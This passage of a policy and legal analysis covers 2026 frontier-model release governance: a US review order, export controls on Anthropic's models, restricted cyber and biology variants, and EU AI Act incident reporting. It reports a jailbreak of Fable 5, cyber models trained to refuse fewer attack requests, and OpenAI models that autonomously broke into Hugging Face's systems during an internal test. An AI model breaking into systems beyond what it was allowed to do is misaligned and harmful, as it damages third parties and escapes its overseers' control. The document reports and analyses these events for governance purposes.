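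The order also treats restricted release as a way to get strong models to defenders. It directs the Department of Homeland Security to help public agencies and critical infrastructure operators obtain cybersecurity tools, including covered models where appropriate. Its examples are rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities, which are much smaller than most of the companies Anthropic named in April.

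The federal review lets officials test a model, but the order doesn't require anyone to publish anything about it. Agencies can share their assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate". California's law does give the public a document, but it doesn't provide for an official test before release.

### The clause that rules out a licence

Section 3(c) provides that nothing in the section on frontier models authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for developing or releasing AI models. This clause limits only what that section authorises, so the federal government might still be able to stop a release by other means.

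The clause limits only what officials can do under that section, and a later section preserves agencies' existing powers under other laws. The order also creates no legally enforceable rights, so a developer could not sue the government for breaking the promise in section 3(c). The Commerce Department kept its power to control exports and used it ten days later.

### The export controls on Mythos 5 and Fable 5

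The White House had already opposed wider access to Mythos Preview in the spring. Officials also fought over how restrictive and mandatory the new testing programme should be, which delayed the order for weeks, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). Anthropic announced about 150 more recipients of Mythos Preview on the day Trump signed the order.

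By the following week, Anthropic was offering two newer models, Claude Mythos 5 to selected partners and Claude Fable 5, with stronger safeguards, to the general public. At 5:21 pm on 12 June, the company received a directive to suspend access to both for all foreign nationals, including those in the United States and those on its own staff. It had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone.

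In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), Anthropic wrote that the letter gave no details of the security concern. The company understood that officials had learned of a "jailbreak", a way of getting a model to ignore its safeguards. Anthropic said the method amounted to asking Fable 5 to read a particular codebase and fix any flaws. It added that the demonstration the company reviewed had found a few minor, already known vulnerabilities that other public models could find without a jailbreak.

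Administration officials, however, maintain that Anthropic failed to respond seriously to concerns Amazon had raised about jailbreaking, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Outsiders can't easily judge between the two accounts. The government had not published the directive when lawyers examined it in Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*.

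In the weeks before Fable 5's launch, Anthropic had worked with the US government, Britain's AI Security Institute and private testers, who together spent thousands of hours trying to break the model's safeguards. It is therefore hard to see the directive as a punishment for refusing a review. A developer can cooperate with the government before a release and still lose the model afterwards.

The government eased its controls on the restricted model, Mythos 5, first. On 26 June Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote to Anthropic that it no longer needed a licence to supply Mythos 5 to organisations on an attached list, or to their foreign employees. Fable 5 remained under control. Lutnick kept the right to change the list "at any time", which gave an official the final decision on every organisation. Under the executive order, the developer and the government choose partners together.

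The Commerce Department lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, and Anthropic restored both models the next day, as it announced in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Fable 5 had been unavailable to its users for 19 days. DW, citing a letter seen by Reuters, reports that Anthropic had agreed, among other things, to proactively look for and address security risks. The company had also promised to work with the government on protocols and standards for releasing the models.

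In its statement, Anthropic supported giving the government the power to block a model, provided that the power comes from a statute and the process is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". It argued that withdrawing every model with a narrow jailbreak would halt almost all new releases, because no developer can yet make a model that resists every jailbreak attempt.

### OpenAI's limited preview

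On 26 June, the same day as Lutnick's letter about Mythos 5, OpenAI released three GPT-5.6 models to a small group of partners. Sol is the most capable, Terra is cheaper, and Luna is the cheapest and fastest.

Two White House offices, one responsible for cybersecurity and the other for science and technology, had asked for the limit, according to Axios, which called it the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, also discussed the model with Lutnick, who wanted to be sure all the relevant parts of government had tested and approved it.

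OpenAI's announcement, *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026), says the company had shown officials its plans and the models' abilities beforehand. It describes the recipients as trusted partners "whose participation has been shared with the government", which suggests that OpenAI chose the partners and told officials who they were. Other reports give the government a larger role. The Next Web (2026), citing Bloomberg, reported that officials were approving access customer by customer, and *GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo* put the number of approved organisations at around 20. OpenAI did not name them, so the public knew less about who had GPT-5.6 than about who had Mythos Preview, whose launch partners Anthropic had named.

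OpenAI found Sol competitive with Anthropic's Mythos Preview on ExploitBench, a benchmark of how well models exploit software flaws, though Sol produced only about a third as much text. In tests on the Chromium and Firefox browsers, Sol found bugs and some of the building blocks of an attack, but it did not produce a complete working attack on its own. OpenAI therefore placed it below "Critical", the level of hacking skill for which the company's policy requires the strictest safeguards.

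OpenAI said it did not believe that "this kind of government access process should become the long-term default", because it kept the best tools from users, businesses, cyberdefenders and partners abroad. The company accepted the restricted release because it saw this as the surest way to reach a broad release within weeks, and said it was working with the administration on a repeatable process for later models.

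State law still applies when the federal government requests a restricted release, and California's exception for conflicting federal contracts does not cover such a request. If GPT-5.6 took more than 10^26 operations to train, supplying it to 20 organisations for their own work counted as deployment, and OpenAI had to publish a transparency report by 26 June.

OpenAI wanted to learn from the preview whether its safeguards interfered with legitimate work, but because it had published prices, it would have had as much trouble as Anthropic presenting the release as an evaluation. It did not need to do so, because it published a system card with the preview. It held back an expanded set of test results until the general launch.

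OpenAI opened the models to users of ChatGPT and its coding tool Codex on 9 July, according to Android Authority's *OpenAI's GPT‑5.6 models are here* (2026), 13 days after the preview began. Fortune (2026) reported that Altman told CNBC the company had made "many changes" during its talks with officials. He did not describe them, and neither side has published enough to show whether they justified the delay. The delay was probably worthwhile if OpenAI fixed a serious weakness that officials had found, but if the changes were minor, 20 organisations had a two-week head start over everyone else for little benefit.

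### Is this licensing in practice?

The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank in Washington, makes the best-developed case against the administration in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. It accepts that no single step created a licence, but argues that the steps together amount to one because the administration now determines what standards a frontier model must meet, who gets it early and when the public can have it.

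The centre bases much of its argument on the export controls. Two weeks after Anthropic lost its models, OpenAI agreed to a limit it disliked. The centre believes that OpenAI had taken note of Anthropic's loss, and that every developer now faces the same implicit threat. It also points out that Congress has passed no law explicitly giving the president this kind of control.

Administration officials answer that the programme is voluntary, and the order's text supports them. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), a fact sheet issued with the order, presents it as a measure to help innovation and cyber defence. A source familiar with the GPT-5.6 talks told Axios that the government stepped in because the model had "Mythos-like" capability, not because it was taking a stricter approach to the industry.

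The disagreement is easier to judge if the June events are separated by what officials could legally enforce.

| | Executive order | Controls on Mythos 5 and Fable 5 | GPT-5.6 preview |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did the developer legally need permission? | No | Yes, to give foreign nationals access | No |
| Who chose the early recipients? | Developer and government together | Commerce Department, from 26 June | OpenAI, reportedly with government approval of each |
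| Did the government publish the standard the model had to meet? | No, the threshold is classified | No | No |
| How did the restriction end? | Not applicable | Commerce lifted it after 18 days | OpenAI launched broadly after 13 days |

"Licensing" is an accurate term for Anthropic's two models, because Lutnick's letter was about when the company did and did not need an export licence. The centre calls this a stark contradiction of section 3(c). That goes too far legally, because the Commerce Department acted under other powers that the order did not affect, but it is fair to say that the licensing contradicted what the administration had led developers to expect.

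The argument is weaker for OpenAI. Axios' source said that the company had been working with the administration on GPT-5.6 since before Anthropic withdrew its models, so fear of export controls can't explain why the talks began. It might still explain why OpenAI gave in. OpenAI had just seen Anthropic lose its best models for two weeks, so it was not in a good position to refuse a request from the same government. The centre adds that the administration gave OpenAI a "green light" on 8 July, the day before the broad release, though a voluntary scheme should not require approval.

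The law firm Ropes & Gray (2026) reached a milder version of the same view based on the order alone. It called the order "voluntary in form" but noted that it creates substantial procedures, including the classified tests and a government-run review window.

Some of the centre's concern is specific to this president. It imagines the administration secretly naming the Republican National Committee a trusted partner before an election while leaving out its Democratic counterpart, or holding back one company's model to help a competitor. It offers no evidence that either has happened, but with no published criteria and no list of partners, outsiders would have trouble noticing if one did.

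The centre also concedes that the action against Anthropic may have been legitimate, and that another administration might have done the same. It wants Congress to give the executive a temporary power to restrict models, with compulsory disclosure and court review. This is close to Anthropic's position, since both would accept something closer to a real licence than the executive order provides, as long as the rules were public and a developer could challenge a decision.

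### The unpublished framework

The White House announced on 3 August that the framework was complete. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) reported that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft. Fortune (2026) reported that staff went through the finished version with companies the next day and that those present agreed to the arrangement.

The administration has not published the framework. The order requires secrecy for the tests but not for the framework, and many people had expected it to be published. A White House official told Axios that being unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone". According to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026), only companies that take part get the details, and it was unclear whether any foreign government could be a trusted partner.

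Most of what is known about the framework's contents comes from people briefed on the meetings. In Axios' *Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026), they describe a covered model as a closed model (one whose developer keeps the weights private) with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks. The framework does not clearly define "state-of-the-art capabilities" or "national security risks". The latter could include help with biological weapons as well as hacking, which would make the framework broader than the tests in the order. During the 30-day review, the models would stay in high-security environments, with limits on employees' access and detailed logs of who used them.

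Because the review leaves out open models, it oddly covers a developer that gives a dangerous model to five banks but not one that publishes the same model's weights. This exemption is unlikely to tempt OpenAI or Anthropic, since few companies would give away their most valuable model to escape a 30-day test. It matters more for companies that publish their weights anyway.

Officials also encouraged companies to share versions as close as possible to public release. That makes sense for testing, since a developer may change a model and its safeguards substantially in the last weeks. But it is hard to reconcile with an order that gives the government access before partners. If partners used a model for six months before its public launch, the government would be testing the nearly finished version months after the first outsiders got access. It would have to test the model twice or miss the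 restricted stage that the order was written for.

Keeping the framework secret may also favour the largest developers. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, reports that a coalition from the left and right wants the framework published, and that open-source developers were largely left out of the preview. Small companies can't prepare for rules they haven't read, though many companies with less advanced models probably won't be covered. The framework was still unpublished in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

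### GPT-6 Astra and the option of declining

OpenAI's next major model, GPT-6 Astra, went through the review within weeks, and the company released it on 3 September. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes Astra as the company's first model to reach the Critical level for hacking. With the right tools, Astra can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step.

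Altman confirmed in Axios' *Altman raises stakes on government scrutiny as AI advances* (2026) that the administration had reviewed the model, and called the process productive. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's co-founder, said that officials had not identified anything the company needed to change, according to The Next Web (2026). Astra went first to business users in OpenAI's Daybreak programme, with a version for paying ChatGPT subscribers to follow. Both versions block the most advanced cyber capabilities.

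Astra was the more dangerous model by OpenAI's own measure, yet the government seems to have asked less of OpenAI than it did over GPT-5.6. This may be because OpenAI had improved its safeguards, which it reports are much harder to get around than Sol's, or because both sides had a settled procedure by September instead of an improvised one. The review may also have become less demanding, which outsiders can't rule out because officials publish neither the standard nor the results. Astra's release is still evidence against the fear that every powerful model would be limited for weeks to customers approved by the government.

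The number of reviews is also hard to establish. *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that in late August the NSA's deputy director said the agency wanted access to "all" AI models but did not say which companies were taking part. The public therefore learns about a model's review only if the developer or an official chooses to mention it, and OpenAI's safety overview for Astra does not mention a review.

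For the same reason, outsiders may not hear when a developer declines. The order sets no penalty for declining, and the developer could still supply its model to partners it chose or sell it to the public. It would have the same duties under state and EU law as if it had taken part, but it would lose the chance to learn whether the government considered the model dangerous before other people had it.

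The larger risk is that officials would first see the model after its release and then impose export controls. A developer that serves the public can rarely tell which users are foreign nationals, so an order that covers only foreigners can force it to withdraw the model from everyone, as happened to Anthropic. A restricted release makes this less likely, because a developer with fifty known customers can check who their staff are, and Lutnick's list shows that officials may restore such customers' access early. A developer that takes part in the review could still face such an order, but a company with a major launch ahead has an obvious reason not to refuse. Altman told Axios that the review of Astra was voluntary, "But we of course did it."

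## Experimental and vetted-user versions: Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5.5-Cyber and Claude Mythos 5

How a developer describes a release can also affect what it publishes. In 2025 Google offered Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public as an experiment and published its safety information three weeks later. OpenAI and Anthropic have since given vetted users special versions, GPT-5.5-Cyber and Claude Mythos 5, of models they also sell to the public. A report on the public version may not cover the risks of the special one.

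### Gemini 2.5 Pro and the "experimental" label

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025. The model was widely available, but Google called it experimental and released it without a model card, the company's equivalent of a system card. On 2 April a spokesperson told Fortune (2025) that Google had tested the model before release and that a safety report and model cards were "forthcoming". Google published the *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025) on 16 April, 22 days after the release.

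*Experts say Gemini 2.5 safety report is too thin* (Gülen, 2025) explained that Google published technical reports only for models it considered past the experimental stage. The Gemini 2.5 Pro model card fits this account, because it put off the detailed technical report until the 2.5 series became "generally available", although people had already been using the model for weeks.

One practical reason to wait is that developers change experimental models often, so a long report can soon be out of date. But a developer can publish a short report and update it, as Google did with this card on 9 May. A model can also be dangerous before its developer considers it finished. Google decided when the experimental stage ended, so it also decided when the full report was due.

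An AI governance expert called the card "meager" and "worrisome", Kahn and Nolan reported in *Google released safety risks report of Gemini 2.5 Pro* (2025). OpenAI also published late, releasing its Deep Research model weeks before the model's system card, according to Fortune.

### The Seoul commitments

Google and other companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a May 2024 summit in Seoul hosted by South Korea and the UK. They voluntarily promised to assess the risks of their frontier models before deploying them, to be open with the public about how they did this, and to explain what part governments and other outsiders played.

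In August 2025, *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’* (Nolan, 2025) reported that 60 UK parliamentarians had signed an open letter accusing Google of breaking these promises. In the letter, published by the campaign group PauseAI (2025), they express "profound concern" about the release. According to TIME, they also ask Google to set a timetable for publishing safety evaluations of future models. Google told TIME that it was fulfilling its commitments, and that the UK's AI Security Institute and other outside testers had checked its models, including Gemini 2.5.

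Google's reply mainly addressed testing, but much of the complaint was about publication. The parliamentarians were right that a card published after three weeks of public use couldn't help anyone decide whether to use the model at launch. It is harder to show that Google broke the text of the commitments, which call for public transparency but set no deadline and don't mention model cards.

No regulator enforces the commitments either. When technology minister Feryal Clark was asked in Parliament in July 2025 whether Google had complied, she said the government expected all signatories to stand by their agreements (Parallel Parliament, *Google*, 2025).

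Google DeepMind's *Model cards* page now lists cards for many of its models, including small ones such as EmbeddingGemma, but it doesn't show how soon after launch each card first appeared. According to a footnote, Google released Gemini 2.0 Pro "as an experimental model only", so the company still uses the category in its records.

If Google released a similar model today, calling it experimental would matter much less. California's law has no exception for experimental models, so a model above the computation threshold would need a transparency report by launch day. Google would struggle to present a service open to the public as mainly an evaluation.

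### GPT-5.5-Cyber

OpenAI released GPT-5.5 to the public in April 2026. On 7 May it began a limited preview of GPT-5.5-Cyber for people who protect critical infrastructure.

OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) describes three levels of access. The public gets GPT-5.5 with its standard safeguards. Vetted defenders get the same model with fewer refusals, which is enough for most security work, such as reviewing code and analysing malware. GPT-5.5-Cyber is for specialists whose work requires more than that, such as testing a system's defences by attacking it with the owner's permission.

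In one of OpenAI's examples, a user asks the model to run an exploit against a live website. The vetted version of GPT-5.5 declines and offers to help the user check their own systems. GPT-5.5-Cyber writes a program to attack the site, tries it on a local test service and breaks in.

OpenAI had trained the preview mainly to refuse less often, and did not intend it to be much better at hacking than GPT-5.5. The full version, released to trusted defenders on 22 June, was better. OpenAI's *Daybreak* (2026) reports that it scored 39.5 per cent on ExploitGym, a test of turning known flaws into working attacks, against 25.95 per cent for GPT-5.5. On CyberGym, which tests whether a model can reproduce known flaws, it scored 85.6 per cent, against 81.8 per cent for GPT-5.5.

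OpenAI does not appear to have published a system card for GPT-5.5-Cyber, and neither announcement mentions one. But it did work on pre-deployment testing with the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a US government body that tests AI models, so US officials probably knew more about the model's risks than the public did.

The public model's system card (OpenAI, 2026) is dated 23 April, two weeks before the preview. Readers could get a fair idea of the preview's hacking skill from the card, because OpenAI had not tried to increase that skill much. They would not learn how readily the preview would help with an attack. By June, anyone relying on the card would also have underestimated the restricted model's hacking skill. OpenAI's announcements gave some of the missing test scores but did not assess the chance of severe harm.

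The same card gives an example of when one report can reasonably cover two versions. OpenAI treats its safety results for GPT-5.5 as good evidence about GPT-5.5 Pro, which is the same underlying model run with more computation. It tests Pro separately where it thinks the extra computation could change the risks or the safeguards needed. GPT-5.5-Cyber had extra training meant to weaken its refusals, so it is harder to assume that the public model's results apply to it.

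### Was GPT-5.5-Cyber new enough to need a report?

If the US state laws covered GPT-5.5, OpenAI had to report separately on the cyber version only if it was a "substantially modified version", which each large developer interprets in its own safety framework. The May preview is a borderline case, because OpenAI had changed the model's willingness to help much more than its skill. The June version is hard to call a minor change, since OpenAI described it as its strongest model yet for finding and helping to patch software flaws.

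GPT-5.6-Cyber, OpenAI's next cyber model, shows how much depends on the test a developer chooses. OpenAI introduced the model on 10 August in *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026). The company measured how often its models carried out advanced hacking requests, such as bypassing a login or combining several exploits.

| Model | Requests completed |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, the public model | 1.5% |
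| GPT-5.6 Sol with looser safeguards for vetted users | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber | 57.3% |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber | 95.0% |

GPT-5.6-Cyber completed about 63 times as many of these requests as the public model, but OpenAI placed both at the "High" level for hacking skill, below "Critical". A developer would need another report if it judged whether a change was substantial by what users could get the model to do, but not if it counted only a move to a new risk level.

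What users can do is the better test for a report on risk, because refusals are one of the main safeguards that keep a skilled model from helping an attacker. OpenAI replaced some of that protection with identity checks, monitoring and limits on approved use. Those measures may work well, but readers can't judge them from the public model's refusals alone.

OpenAI released GPT-5.6-Cyber and promised to publish its system card "at a later date". If California's law required a separate report for the model, that report was due by the time customers got access. OpenAI could argue that the announcement was enough because it included a short risk assessment, or that the system card for GPT-5.6 Sol already covered the model.

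The EU rules would instead have OpenAI update its risk assessment of GPT-5.5 to cover the cyber version, though the public might never see the update.

### GPT-Rosalind

GPT-Rosalind is OpenAI's model for biology and drug discovery. It launched on 16 April 2026 as a research preview for approved business customers in the United States, according to The Decoder. OpenAI does not seem to have published a system card for this first version.

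OpenAI did publish a system card for the next version, which it built by training GPT-5.5 further on life-science data. The *GPT-Rosalind-5.5 System Card* (2026), dated 3 June, says that access is limited to qualified scientists, research institutes and government partners. Applicants must show that they do legitimate research, have proper safety oversight and can control who uses the model.

OpenAI trained GPT-Rosalind-5.5 not to refuse sophisticated biology questions, though it should still refuse malicious requests for help making a biological weapon. The company also left out the automated monitors that can stop its public models partway through a dangerous answer. It describes customer vetting as the primary safeguard. The card for GPT-5.5 does not mention either change.

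The Rosalind card is fairly short because it concentrates on what differs from GPT-5.5. OpenAI ran new tests in biology and chemistry, where it rated the model High but below Critical. It also found that the model was no better at hacking than GPT-5.5. The company relied on its earlier assessment of GPT-5.5 for the risk that AI might speed up its own development, reasoning that the extra biology data was irrelevant to that risk.

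This is a sensible way to report on a variant if the earlier assessment still applies. Repeating every test would take time and add little information, while reusing the old card unchanged would leave out the new risks. However, readers need both documents to understand the model.

A restricted model isn't always more capable than a broadly released one. GPT-Rosalind-5.5 did better than GPT-5.5 at helping with laboratory work (63.2 per cent to 55.8 per cent on one of OpenAI's tests), but slightly worse at solving problems in virology experiments. OpenAI had not trained it specifically on virology or on making biological threats, and it did worse in these areas than GPT-5.5 Pro, which OpenAI distributed more broadly. The main reason to restrict GPT-Rosalind-5.5 was therefore that it would answer more questions, with fewer safeguards.

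OpenAI ended GPT-Rosalind's research preview and opened the model to eligible organisations worldwide, according to a September update to *Introducing GPT‑Rosalind for life sciences research* (2026). A subscription alone still doesn't give access, as OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind for life sciences research* explains.

OpenAI's approach to documenting these models changed several times during 2026:

| Restricted version | Released | What OpenAI published about its risks |
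|---|---|---|
| GPT-Rosalind | April | No system card found |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber, preview | May | No system card found |
| GPT-Rosalind-5.5 | June | Its own system card |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber, full version | June | No system card found |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber | August | A short assessment, with a system card promised for later |
| GPT-6 Cyber | November | Its own system card |
| GPT-Rosalind-6 | By late November | An addendum to a system card |

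In June, OpenAI published a card for the biology model but apparently not for the cyber model released the same month, although both came from GPT-5.5 and went only to vetted users. By November OpenAI was more consistent. Its announcement of its newest security model, *GPT‑6 Cyber*, links to a system card at the top of the page, even though *OpenAI Unveils GPT-6 Cyber* (Abdullahi, 2026) reports that only authorised security researchers can use the model. OpenAI's *Deployment safety* page lists both that card and the Rosalind addendum. The company has not tied this practice to any published rule, so it could change again.

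### Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 for general use and Claude Mythos 5 for selected users, starting with members of Project Glasswing. Anthropic says they are the same underlying model. It lifted some of the safeguards for Mythos 5.

Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) explains that Fable 5's safeguards are meant to stop ordinary users from getting help with hacking infrastructure or with sensitive biology. Anthropic sends some of these users' requests to a weaker model instead. It was relying on these safeguards to make a model of the same class as Mythos Preview safe enough for everyone.

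A single Anthropic system card covers both Mythos 5 and Fable 5, which makes sense for results that depend on the underlying model they share. For example, Anthropic tested Mythos 5 for misaligned behaviour, such as deceiving users or cooperating with misuse, and found a low level, similar to that of Claude Opus 4.8, an earlier model. It concluded that Fable 5 would be similar because of the shared model.

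Here Anthropic tested the version with fewer safeguards and applied the result to the public one. This is safer than the reverse, because extra safeguards are more likely to prevent harmful behaviour than to add it. If a developer tests only the public version, that version's filters may block the requests that a vetted user could make.

Readers of a joint card must keep track of which version each result describes. Two days after publication, Anthropic corrected figures in three sections that had "Mythos" in place of "Fable". Such a mistake matters more in a section on hacking or biology, where the two versions can behave very differently.

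Mythos 5 would have needed a report if Anthropic had released it alone and the state laws covered it, because it was a new model. Once Anthropic had reported on Fable 5, the case for a second report was weak. The laws require a new report when a developer modifies the model. Both versions use the same model, so changing only the filters around it might not count as a modification.

A less open developer could take advantage of this by publishing a report on the public version and how well its filters work, while giving fifty companies the same model without them. The report would cover the right model but include little information about the riskier, unfiltered use. Anthropic's card covers both versions, so readers can learn about much of the restricted version's risk, but they can't check how carefully the company vets its users or monitors what they do.

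Anthropic did the same with the next pair, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which its 1 September card describes as "two configurations" of one model. Releasing the two together also made a public report more likely, because a public launch can trigger the reporting rule in Anthropic's policy. GPT-5.5-Cyber came out two weeks after the public model and its card, so OpenAI had no public launch that day to prompt another card.

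## OpenAI's internal research model: duties when nothing is released

GPT-5.5-Cyber and Claude Mythos 5 each went to a limited group of vetted users, but a developer can also keep a model to itself. In California, a developer doesn't have to publish a transparency report for a model with no outside users, and lawyers disagree about whether EU law covers such a model. The disagreement began to matter in July 2026, when OpenAI models broke into another company's systems during an internal test.

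On 16 July the model-sharing site Hugging Face disclosed that an autonomous AI agent had attacked it. Five days later OpenAI revealed that its own models were responsible, according to *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026). OpenAI had been testing the hacking skills of two models: GPT-5.6 Sol, which had gone on general sale on 9 July, and a powerful unreleased model. *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* (Andrš, 2026) quotes OpenAI's later technical report, which found that an "internal-only research model had the broadest confirmed role in the incident".

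OpenAI informed both the EU's AI Office and the public. Hennis (2026), in *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed*, doubts that the EU AI Act required this. If such reports are voluntary, a company can decline to file them for later incidents. Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* reports that a Commission spokesperson confirmed in September that OpenAI had filed no formal report on another security problem, the RubyGems incident. The AI Office knew about it and was in contact with the company.

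### Did EU law require a report?

Under Article 55(1)(c) of the EU AI Act, the provider of a model with systemic risk must report serious incidents to the AI Office "without undue delay". The Commission has published a template for these reports and makes clear that filing one is not an admission of wrongdoing, as act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* explains. The duty already applied in July, but the AI Office could not yet enforce it. Until 2 August it could engage with developers only informally, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*

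Whether OpenAI owed a report depends on how serious the incident was and whether the Act covered the models involved.

Article 3(49) defines a serious incident as one that leads to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU rules that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. The law firm DLA Piper (2025) notes that many of these terms are undefined or vague. The break-in injured nobody and did limited financial damage, so it fits the definition poorly unless, for example, it exposed personal data in breach of EU law. But the Commission also expects reports of serious security breaches involving a model with systemic risk, even if nobody gets hurt. A case where a model breaks into another company's systems on its own is a strong candidate for such a report.

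Bastians and Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, conclude that this incident was reportable but that future ones may not be. Whether a future incident is reportable could depend on which models are involved.

OpenAI had good reason to report a serious incident involving GPT-5.6 Sol, whatever the legal position of the research model. Sol had been on general sale for a week when Hugging Face disclosed the attack, and if European customers could use it, OpenAI had placed it on the EU market. OpenAI had switched off some of Sol's usual safeguards for the test, but the Commission treats a model as the same model through all the changes its developer makes.

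If OpenAI repeated the test next year using only an unreleased model, and that model attacked another company, the damage could be the same even though no model on the market was involved.

Zhang (2026), in *当“未发布AI模型”进入法律视野*, interprets the Act's definitions as excluding such a model, so that the duty to report incidents begins only when the developer supplies the model to someone. Zhang considers this a flaw in the law.

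Andrš disagrees, arguing that the Act may cover models their developers never release publicly, and warns companies not to assume that in-house models are exempt. Andrš thinks this is especially important for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems create new versions of themselves without human help. Much of that work would happen inside the developer, before any customer saw the result.

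### Four ways the Act might cover internal use

Pistillo examined the question in detail before the incident. The memorandum gives four readings of Article 2(1), which defines the Act's scope. All four concern AI systems, meaning models combined with the other components they need to do a job, such as an interface and access to tools.

To see how these readings work, suppose that the five banks in the Heron example never got access to the imagined model, and that only the developer's engineers in San Francisco and Dublin use it, through a coding tool.

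Article 2(1)(a) covers providers that put an AI system into service, which under Article 3(11) includes supplying it "for own use in the Union". The company arguably does this by giving the Dublin engineers the coding tool. This is the most natural of the four readings because the definition expressly mentions a company's own use. It is less clear what "in the Union" requires, for instance whether one engineer in Dublin logging in to a computer in California is enough.

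The same article covers providers that place a system on the market. The legal test is supply for use on the EU market in the course of a commercial activity, and Pistillo argues that a company's use of a system in its own business could qualify. The EU's deforestation regulation defines commercial activity to include use in a trader's own business, and the Commission's guidelines on general-purpose models list a model "used for internal processes" among their examples of placing on the market. Pistillo admits that this reading stretches the ordinary meaning of the phrase, which normally suggests a customer. The reading would also leave little difference between placing a system on the market and putting it into service, which the Act treats as separate events.

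Article 2(1)(b) covers deployers based or located in the EU. The Act defines a deployer as anyone who uses an AI system under their own authority, whereas in California a developer "deploys" a model only by supplying it to an outsider. The company's Dublin office could therefore be a deployer of Heron just by using it. On this reading, the company would have a user's duties, which are lighter under the Act than a developer's.

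Article 2(1)(c) covers companies outside the EU if people in the EU use a system's output. The Act could therefore apply even if the Dublin engineers have no access to Heron, for example if their colleagues in San Francisco use it to design a better training method and the Dublin team uses the results.

All four readings require some connection with the EU, so a developer that kept both the system and its output in the United States could avoid them all, however dangerous the model was.

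### From the system to the model

Article 55 requires providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk to report incidents. Even if the Act covers Heron's coding tool as a system, the developer doesn't necessarily have this duty for Heron itself.

Pistillo uses Recital 97 to argue that a model can be on the market without being released to customers. Under the recital, a model counts as placed on the market when its provider builds it into its own AI system and puts that system into service. Developers nearly always build such a system to do serious work with a model, because the model needs access to code, computers and other tools. On this reading, Heron would be on the market from May, when the engineers started using it, even though no customer ever received it.

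Pistillo also argues from the law's purpose. If the Act covered internal systems but excluded those built on general-purpose models, it would regulate a company's weaker internal AI and exempt its most powerful, which legislators are unlikely to have wanted.

The main objection is the wording of Article 2(1)(a), which covers an AI system once a provider puts it into service but mentions general-purpose models only in connection with placing them on the market. Pistillo speculates that legislators saw no need to mention putting models into service because Recital 97 already dealt with models inside systems. This is possible, but it would be odd for an important extension of the law to appear only in a recital, because a recital can help interpret an article but cannot add to it.

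The argument is still plausible, because a court could treat Recital 97 as explaining what "placing on the market" means instead of adding a new trigger. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) also concludes that most general-purpose models in working internal use would be covered this way, but it relies on Pistillo's memorandum for this point, so it is not independent support.

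### Purely internal processes and systemic risk

Another sentence of Recital 97 exempts a company's own model from the duties for models when the company uses it for "purely internal processes". These processes must not be essential for providing a product or service to others, and people's rights must not be affected.

Heron would fit this exclusion if it only booked meeting rooms, but the exclusion would be harder to claim if Heron wrote much of the code for the products its developer sells. The developer could argue that Heron was useful but not essential, because its engineers wrote code without Heron until May and could do so again. That argument weakens as a company relies more on its models.

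Under the next sentence of the recital, however, general-purpose models with systemic risk "should always be subject to the relevant obligations under this Regulation" because of their potentially significant negative effects. This is one of the best arguments for covering an internal frontier model. The sentence comes directly after the exclusion and seems intended to limit it, since "always" would otherwise add very little. Pistillo quotes the exclusion in a footnote but does not discuss this sentence.

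A developer could answer that "relevant obligations" means those the articles impose, and that these begin when it places the model on the market. It could also point to the next sentence, which excludes models from the definition of a general-purpose model while their developers use them solely for research, development and prototyping before placing them on the market. A model outside that definition can hardly be a general-purpose model with systemic risk.

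The three sentences can be reconciled. The word "always" means that a developer using a very powerful model in its daily business cannot rely on the exclusion for internal processes. But the word does not by itself mean that a model has been placed on the market, so a developer that has only trained and tested a model still has a reasonable argument that the Act doesn't apply yet.

It is not clear which of these descriptions fits OpenAI's research model. The company was testing the model when the incident happened, which supports applying the exclusion for testing before release. But if staff had already been using it for ordinary work, Pistillo would treat it as in service, and the exclusion would have ended.

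### The exception for scientific research

A developer might also rely on Article 2(6), which exempts AI systems and models, and their output, if a company "specifically developed" them for scientific research and uses them for that "sole purpose". Unlike the exclusion for testing before release, this exemption can still apply after people start using the model.

The exception for scientific research is narrow, and OpenAI's phrase "research model" does not by itself show that the model qualifies. Pistillo stresses the words "specifically" and "sole", which require scientific research to be the only reason for building and using the model. A general-purpose model that helps scientists but also writes product code would not qualify.

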